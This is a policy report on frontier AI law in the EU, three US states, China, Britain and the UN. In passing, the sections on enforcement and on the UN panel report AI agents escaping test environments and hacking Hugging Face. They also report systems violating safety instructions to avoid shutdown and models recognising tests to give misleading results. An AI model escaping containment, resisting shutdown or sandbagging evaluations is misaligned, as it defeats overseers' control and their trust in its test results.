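A developer that crosses the threshold usually has to assess risk by looking for dangerous capabilities and propensities, working out how they could lead to harm, and recording the results. The EU also requires it to reduce the risks it finds. A regulator can fine a developer that skips the assessment, even if no accident has happened.

Independent evaluators test the model, while auditors examine whether the company did what the law and its own policies require. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, described the use of outside experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The wording is somewhat looser, since the Act requires evaluation and the Code of Practice commits its signatories to using outside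 evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Where an outside check is compulsory, a developer that refuses it breaks the law, but one that gets a bad result may face only embarrassment unless the result reveals another breach.

Developers must report incidents within a set time of discovering them, and a late report is a breach even if nobody was at fault for the incident. California allows 15 days, or less if people are in imminent danger, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. The EU Code's deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

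Under a system of prior approval, a developer must get a regulator's permission before releasing a model, as a drug company must before selling a medicine. Releasing a model without permission is illegal even if the model turns out to be harmless. Neither the EU nor any of the three states requires prior approval for general-purpose models.

A prohibition goes further, because testing cannot make a banned system legal. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover. Legislators could write this ban fairly easily because the forbidden output is easier to describe than a forbidden level of general capability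 would be.

The European Commission can order a developer to limit a model's availability in the EU, take it off the market or recall it, and can fine a developer that disobeys. Each order deals with one model after a problem has come to light, and it cannot remove open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

Liability applies after someone has suffered harm. It doesn't require an AI statute, because victims can sue for negligence and officials can use older laws on nuisance or deception. The new state laws do little to make suing easier. Illinois, for instance, gives private citizens no right to sue over a breach of its law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

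### The EU AI Act

Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then.

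For the first year the Commission could only talk to developers about compliance, but on 2 August 2026 it gained enforcement powers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), officials may now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a developer can be fined solely for refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation. Without this rule, a developer might do better by hiding the evidence of a breach.

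The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, and national authorities handle most other AI systems. The office may be too small for the work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

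In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amendments also introduced the ban on sexual images. They did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, so the delay affected a company that sells software for ranking job applicants much more than it affected OpenAI.

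### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and manage catastrophic risk. Before making a new frontier model available to third parties, a developer must also post a report about the model on its website, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The law forbids false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

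SB 53 holds developers to the safety standards they set for themselves, rather than requiring models to reach a particular level of safety. The state can therefore act when a company breaks its commitments, but not because those commitments are weak. A developer can also weaken its framework, as Anthropic did in February, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Suppose following its framework would delay a release by a month and cost the company $50 million. A penalty deters only if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from breaking the law, so a single $1 million fine would not deter the company even if detection were certain. An EU fine of €600 million would deter it if the chance of detection were above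 about one in twelve (ignoring the exchange rate). California must therefore rely mostly on publicity, on employees who speak up, and on managers who prefer not to break the law.

In 2026 California added laws on independent AI safety verifiers (SB 813) and AI auditors (AB 1405). As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have made auditors enrol with the state, while SB 813 would have let private bodies certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Such protection gives developers a reason to submit to voluntary checks. However, victims bear the losses if the certifier is lax, and developers that can choose their certifier have a reason to look for a lenient one.

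New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois copied those figures in its SB 315, enacted in July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) regards the three laws together as an emerging national standard for transparency.

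Illinois went further than the other two by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. According to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, the auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts of interest. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report.

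This improves on the White House Accord because the auditor can measure the company against a statute and state officials receive the results. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer complies with its own framework and the internal controls behind it. A company with an undemanding framework could pass every year while its models became more dangerous. The developer also hires its own auditor, as under the Accord.

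### China

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, filing works much like licensing, because officials can test the model and withhold registration. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services.

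A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions and tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The second limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

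The tests cover discrimination, privacy, subversion of state power and damage to China's image. They are therefore better at showing whether a chatbot will produce content the government objects to than whether an agent will break out of a testing environment. The Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A provider that breaks the rules may receive a warning, an order to correct the fault or a suspension of its service, as well as penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

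### What developers must do before release

| Law | Before or at release | Afterwards | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks | Report serious incidents and continue to manage risks | €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Follow the framework, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
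| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework and a report | Follow the framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish a framework and a report | As in New York, with an annual audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's Interim Measures | Pass a security assessment and register, if the service could influence the public | Correct and report illegal content | Suspension of the service, besides penalties under other laws |

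Only China requires something close to permission to release a model. The EU requires developers to make a model safer before selling it, but the developer first judges whether it has done enough, and the Commission can disagree later. The state laws require only disclosure before release, but developers must then keep any commitments they disclose.

### Congress and the attempts to override state laws

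The United States has no federal statute on the safety of frontier models, and for over a year much of the argument in Washington has been about whether states may have their own. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to restrict state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. It also cut off some broadband funds from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

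Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes two later attempts to override state AI laws: a White House outline for legislation in March, and a Federal Trade Commission proposal in July to treat some state laws as invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. Neither is a statute, and Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor an agency can abolish state laws. Pressure on states can still succeed before a judge decides whether it is lawful. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one while lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department were pending.

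The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A strict AI law still depends on Republican support. Democrats can pass a bill in the House on their own, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. Trump can also veto a bill, and an override takes two thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

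The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the summer, may be the bill with the best prospects. It would require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports from developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes its strongest clause, which would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk." No law in the three states gives an official a comparable power.

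The original bill would also have stopped states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. In November, Trahan released an outline that would make the federal law a minimum, so states could keep stricter laws but not weaker ones. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If she does, the bill may satisfy the states but lose the Republican votes it needs.

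*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a debate on this dispute held on 1 December. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a clause blocking state rules for three years, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wanted one national standard because differing state definitions confuse companies and burden small ones most. His argument is strong for consumer software sold by start-ups but weaker for frontier safety, where the three state laws are similar and mainly bind companies with over $500 million in revenue. His group also estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's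 own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

Other proposals in Congress go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to oversee it. Representative Ted Lieu plans a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents, which would close part of the gap in existing computer intrusion laws.

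### Britain

The UK also lacks a statute for frontier models. In September, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament about agents that had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) acknowledged that the AI Security Institute had itself reported such an incident. Even an organisation that specialises in testing these models can therefore fail to contain one.

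*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. They include the lack of any statutory power to access a model, to control its use inside the developer's company, or to stop unsafe development. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

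A House of Commons select committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator could pause dangerous training or forbid a release. The separation is useful because developers now cooperate with the institute voluntarily and might share less with it if its staff could also punish them.

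In October the British government moved quietly towards statutory powers by adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, the institute's access to models may no longer depend on developers' goodwill. The clause would be harder to enforce against developers with few staff or assets in Britain.

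Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He set out principles for an international agreement, including that AI should do what people want and that people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also reports that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. For now, he has asked developers to be transparent and to work with the institute, but they can decline.

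### Enforcement up to December 2026

By early December, the Commission had not fined any developer under the rules for general-purpose models, and no penalty under SB 53 had become public. The New York law had not taken effect and the Illinois audits were more than a year away. Officials in Brussels and California had nevertheless begun to act.

The Commission first used its new powers to ask selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in September. After the summer's incidents, the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and more detailed ones in November. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture. She added that developers sometimes do not know what their own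 agents are doing. A duty to report cannot solve that problem unless developers must also monitor their agents.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

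The case may depend on whether the Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would become applicable if a model got out and affected the EU market. Some lawyers disagree, and on the official's reading the law would begin to apply only once the damage had started. Bloomberg's sources suggested a different argument, that the incidents revealed a failure to assess risk during internal research. This fits the Act's purpose better, because the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess dangers from development as well as from use. The Commission would still have to connect that duty to a model the company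 sells or intends to sell in the EU.

California moved faster by using older law. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models, tested them in an environment with known weaknesses, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. On this account, the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable.

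Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the risky conduct. OpenAI replied that every major developer faces the same challenge and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An industry-wide problem may make it harder to prove that OpenAI fell below the normal standard of care, although it does not excuse one company's negligence.

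The lawsuit supports AlgorithmWatch's claim that governments can act under existing law, but it also shows gaps in that law. Bonta says OpenAI left detailed questions about the incidents unanswered, and he must now persuade a court that long-standing law on unfair business practices or public nuisance covers a software test. Florida's attorney general has tried an even more direct approach, asking a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a judge agreed, the order would resemble a licence condition imposed without a legislature's vote.

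### A dangerous capability found during internal use

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has revenue of $20 billion and a new model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its engineers already use the model to write code, and the company plans to sell it worldwide in four months. During a routine test, staff discover that the model can break into the control systems of a power grid without human help. The model has not attacked anyone or tried to deceive its developers.

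Under EU law, the company should already have notified the Commission of the model because of its size. The discovery is probably not a serious incident, since nothing has gone wrong yet, so it triggers no reporting deadline. Whether the company must reduce the risk immediately depends on the exemption for development before release. A recital to the Act also suggests that a model used only for internal processes does not count as on the market, provided those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights in the EU. The engineers' coding might qualify, unless the code goes into a service that Europeans use.

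If the developer has signed the Code of Practice, it has promised to continue developing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it judges them unacceptable, it would have to add safeguards or stop. Any developer would have to address the danger before selling the model in the EU, and the Commission could restrict or withdraw the model if the safeguards proved inadequate. The European rules would probably affect the release but might leave the company largely free for the next four months.

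In California, the company must assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* reports that these summaries are due every three months, so officials might learn of the capability before the model's release, while the engineers were still using it. They would receive the summary in confidence and could not order the company to stop. The 15-day deadline would not apply, because a capability found in an honest test does not meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

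Whether the company could legally continue would depend mostly on its own framework. If the framework promised to suspend internal use when a model reached this capability, continuing that use would break the law and could cost the company $1 million. If it promised only to consider further measures, the company could consider them, decide to continue and still comply. In either case, the company would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment when it released the model.

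Illinois would also receive a risk assessment. Its deadlines for reporting incidents are shorter, at 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency. Before the governor signed the bill, MS Law Group listed loss of control and incidents signalling a materially increased catastrophic risk among the events a developer must report. A lawyer could argue that the discovery belongs in the second category, but a test result is not obviously an incident. From 2028, an auditor would examine whether the company had followed its framework after the discovery, which makes it riskier for the company to ignore an inconvenient promise. But the audit is annual, so it might take place several months after the release.

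The outcome would change if the model used its new ability on a real power company during those four months. A blackout in Europe would trigger the AI Act even on the Commission official's narrow reading. If people were injured, California's reporting deadline would also apply, and the victims could sue. Until then, all three laws would leave the decision to keep using the model mainly to the company that built it.

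## What the United Nations can and cannot require

The EU and the American states can bind a developer because it sells to people who live there, but no UN body can make a rule that OpenAI or Anthropic must obey. The UN deals with states. It can recommend that they legislate, give them a place to negotiate treaties and, in rare cases, order them to legislate.

### Recommendations, orders and treaties

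The UN's powers come from its Charter, a treaty signed in 1945. Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, which may discuss nearly any international question and make recommendations about it. The Assembly can bind members on the UN's internal affairs, such as how much each pays towards the budget, but it cannot require them to pass domestic laws. At the drafting conference in San Francisco, the Philippines proposed letting the Assembly make rules of international law, but the committee responsible rejected the proposal by 26 votes to 1.

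The Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII, which lets it order sanctions and other measures, or authorise force, once it determines that something threatens or breaks the peace. States cannot object that these measures interfere in their domestic affairs, because the Charter exempts such measures from its rule against interference.

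Each of these decisions needs nine votes, and any permanent member can defeat it by voting against it. An AI resolution with 14 votes in favour would fail if the United States voted against it. An abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member can let a text it dislikes pass by abstaining.

States also negotiate treaties at the UN, but a treaty binds only those that join it, and they can usually leave. More than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never did, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to withdraw because they feared Russia.

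| Instrument | Agreement needed | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | A majority, or two thirds on important questions | Nobody, except on the UN's own affairs |
| Security Council decision under Chapter VII | Nine of 15 votes, with no permanent member against | All UN members |
| Treaty negotiated by consensus | No negotiating state objects | The states that join |
| Treaty adopted by vote | Usually two thirds of the states voting | The states that join |

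An AI treaty would affect American developers only if the president ratified it with the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and Congress would probably also have to pass a law to carry it out. If every senator voted, Democrats would need 11 Republicans to reach two thirds.

Recommendations can still lead to law. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a resolution with no binding force. States later wrote much of it into their constitutions and into two treaties, which did not take effect until 1976.

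### Resolutions 1373 and 1540

The Security Council has come closest to legislating in two resolutions, on terrorism and on weapons of mass destruction. It unanimously adopted the first, resolution 1373, on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. Until then, the Council had mostly ordered measures against a particular country or group. This resolution applied to every state and had no end date. States had to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' money without delay, refuse them refuge, and treat terrorist acts as serious offences in national law. They had 90 days to report to a new committee on what they had done. The resolution made several duties from a 1999 treaty binding on all states, though only four had ratified the treaty by then.

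The Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, also unanimously. Investigators had recently exposed the network through which the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Existing treaties dealt mainly with what governments did. The Council now ordered all states to adopt and enforce laws forbidding any non-state actor to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to help anyone do so. States also had to account for dangerous materials, guard them and control their export.

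In *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), the German international lawyer Stefan Talmon argued that legislation is distinguished by the general and abstract duties it imposes. Both resolutions impose such duties, which is why many governments objected. During the debate before resolution 1540, India warned that a Council with legislative powers could upset the balance between it and the General Assembly, and refused to accept obligations from treaties it had not signed. Pakistan, then a Council member, doubted that a body whose permanent members all had nuclear weapons should write rules on them for everyone else, but eventually voted in favour.

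The Council's defenders could reply that every state accepted its authority by joining the UN, and that a treaty open to refusal would have left havens for terrorists and smugglers. The resolutions also let each state write its own statute. These are good reasons for using the power in an emergency but weaker ones for using it routinely, because 15 governments would then be making permanent law for 193, and no court has clear authority to review their decisions.

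Enforcement is also limited. Nearly every state has reported on its measures under resolution 1540, but the committee that reads the reports cannot punish a state that doesn't enforce its laws. Sanctions would require another Council decision, subject to the same vetoes.

### What an AI resolution on this model would need

An AI resolution of this kind would order states to pass laws that bind developers. The Council would first have to determine that some danger from AI threatens international peace and security. The danger need not come from a hostile government. In 2014 the Council determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat, though it issued no Chapter VII orders. A swarm of agents attacking computers in several countries could qualify on the same reasoning.

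The resolution would also need to define what states must prevent. Resolution 1373 left terrorism undefined, and some governments used it to justify laws against their political opponents. If the Council ordered states to prevent "loss of control" of AI without defining the term, a government could apply it to a chatbot that criticised the president.

The Council could impose clearer duties by ordering each state to require anyone who trains a model above a compute threshold on its territory to notify an authority, test the model, protect its parameters from theft and report serious incidents. Most states host no such developer, so the law would place little burden on them, and a developer could not escape regulation by moving to one of them. But a threshold written into the resolution would soon become outdated. The Council could let a committee adjust it, but Council committees normally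 decide by consensus, so any of the 15 members could block a change.

Someone would also have to check that states comply. The committee for resolution 1540 relies on about nine experts, who mostly study documents. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for the EU's AI Office.

The hardest requirement to meet is that no permanent member vetoes the resolution. Resolution 1540 was easy for the permanent members to support because it restricted non-state actors and not their own arsenals. An AI resolution with the same structure would exempt government laboratories but still restrict private companies in the United States and China, the two countries with the most to lose commercially. Widening the exemption would win more support, but the resolution would then protect people less.

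The permanent members might accept a narrower resolution on biological weapons. A terrorist who uses an AI model to design a pathogen already breaks the laws that resolution 1540 requires, but a developer whose model helps him without the company's knowledge probably does not. The Council could close that gap by ordering states to make developers test for this capability before release. President Trump showed some interest in the subject in September 2025, when he told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using AI for verification.

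### The positions taken in September 2026

France convened a Security Council debate on AI on 23 September 2026. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said concerns about AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global structure, according to The Free Press Journal (2026). Hürriyet Daily News reported that he wanted governments to build their own expertise and institutions, and to focus their cooperation on sharing best practices.

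Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age and said the international community must regulate AI to get the most from it and avoid the worst. Miliband wanted a single set of global standards for safe development, but he planned to pursue them during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that cannot make law and excludes most UN members.

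China's position is harder to classify. Fu Cong called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. He also insisted that countries should be free to choose their AI technologies, warned against rival blocs and urged states to promote open-source models. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, so promoting them would help these companies win users abroad. It also limits what any later rule could achieve, because nobody can recall models that have already been downloaded.

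The two executives asked for more than the United States would accept. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and wanted publicly accountable governments to help shape the main decisions. Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better means of verification, and international reporting of serious safety incidents. The Council could make most of these measures binding on states.

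Of the four permanent members discussed here, France and Britain favoured common rules and China favoured regulation in general terms. The American position alone could defeat a broad resolution to set up a new regulator. It might allow a narrow one carried out by national authorities, although Kratsios's view that Americans' own representatives should legislate for Americans is hard to reconcile with any UN order to Congress.

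### What the UN has built so far

On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created, without a vote, a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance (UN General Assembly, official record of *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity until February 2029.

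The Assembly agreed to create the panel but divided over appointing its members in February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The vote was 117 in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* reported that the American government considered the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so the United States could not block the appointments alone.

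In its preliminary report, published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that cases of agents breaking instructions are accumulating. In laboratory settings, some systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Such experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. The panel also warned that some models can recognise a test and produce misleading results, which makes it harder to measure how common the problem is.

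The panel also found that governments mostly receive whatever test data developers choose to share, so assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding statutes to company codes, and found little evidence about how well any of them work. Supporters of legislation can therefore cite the panel on the weakness of voluntary arrangements, but not as proof that statutes work better.

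None of this obliges anyone to act. The Assembly asked the panel for an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report and shorter thematic briefs. The panel reviews existing research and has no power to demand access to a model or a company's records, so it lacks the same information that it describes others as lacking. Its findings are still useful to a legislature that has no experts of its own, and they may be harder to dismiss than those of a rival government. The panel expects to publish a full report in 2027.

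The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its purpose is to discuss cooperation and share best practices and lessons, according to Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*. Guterres called there for a global system to govern AI, Africanews reported, but governments took on no legal duties by attending. They will meet again in New York in May 2027.

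Around the time of the Geneva meetings, Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), considered binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the present political climate, according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). His colleague Bilel Jamoussi thought technical standards were a more practical place to begin. In 2025 the ITU adopted what it calls the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general models on which many applications rely. A Chinese state-backed institute is now leading the ITU's work to turn the standard into a testing system.

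Such standards are voluntary, but they can gain legal force. A legislature can refer to one in a statute, and World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. Whoever writes a standard can therefore influence what later counts as a safe model, often with less public scrutiny than a treaty would get.

At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by independent and credible oversight, Arab News reported. At the closing press conference, he called on them only to "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX. The framework would include coordinated testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. Gill also told Goldberg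 he wanted common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents and near misses.

According to HeadTopics, Gill said before the summit that the framework would help countries build their own safety institutions and would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Nothing agreed at Bridgetown therefore binds a state or a company. Oversight of this kind can be independent, but it is compulsory only if a national law or a treaty gives the overseers access. A common method of reporting incidents would still help, because a small country could learn of a fault before it caused damage there. Guterres leaves office at the end of December and intends to recommend the subject to his successor, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

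Other efforts outside these UN bodies include Stubb and Støre's call for a new institution, the Paris Call, and the dialogue between the United States and China.

### Access and a say for developing countries

Most governments that attend UN meetings on AI have no frontier developer to regulate. According to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China has 15%, and the rest of the world has 10%. The panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. The July Dialogue partly corrected this. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined such a debate.

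These countries worry about missing the benefits of AI as well as suffering its harms. At the vote on the panel's members, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries. It called for frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance, according to a United Nations meeting summary. TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks* reported that Mottley warned in Bridgetown that inequality would grow if the capacity to develop and govern AI stayed in a few wealthy regions. Guterres has proposed a fund for this purpose with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the summit's closing statement named no donors, Berliner Zeitung reported.

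Giving more countries a say in the rules would also improve them. The panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A developer that tests only in English would miss these problems, and so would a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento that relied on the developer's tests.

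Universal participation, however, makes agreement difficult. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker. The Security Council needs far fewer governments to agree, but most developing countries have no seat on it in any given year. If the Council ordered them to pass AI laws, it would provoke the same grievance as resolution 1540. Countries such as Barbados, which has no vote on the Council, would have to follow rules that either of the two leading AI powers could have vetoed.

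### Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade, and those talks provide some evidence about how negotiations over AI law might go. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons because a pilot controls them remotely. The Free Press Journal reported that Kentaro Toyama, a professor of information technology, said a Russian drone apparently using AI chose its own target in August 2026 and killed three Ukrainians.

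Advocates of regulation want people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. "Meaningful" excludes control that exists only on paper. Suppose an officer must approve each target that software proposes. At 60 targets an hour, she has a minute for each one to look for civilians and check whether the information is recent. At 600, she has six seconds, so she still makes every decision but can do little except press the button.

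A ship's defences may have to shoot down a missile before anyone could approve the shot. The crew can still control the system beforehand by deciding where and when to switch it on and what it may fire at. A sensible rule would therefore have to cover how well the operator understands the system, how much time is available, where the system operates and whether it can be stopped. Such a rule would resemble the idea of authorised scope for civilian agents.

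States have not agreed on a definition. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which need not mean manual control of each attack. In 2018 China proposed a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that required, among other things, that the weapon be impossible to stop once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban using that definition would forbid very little.

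The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Existing humanitarian law, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, already applies to these weapons, and the dispute is over whether to add rules specifically for them.

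In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on such rules. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. The newspaper attributed the vote to the General Assembly, but the ICRC placed it in the Assembly's First Committee, where all members prepare disarmament resolutions for a final vote, so the final count may differ. In the reported vote, 97% of the states voting for or against supported the resolution, but it did not oblige them to negotiate.

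### How the consensus rule weakened the Geneva mandate

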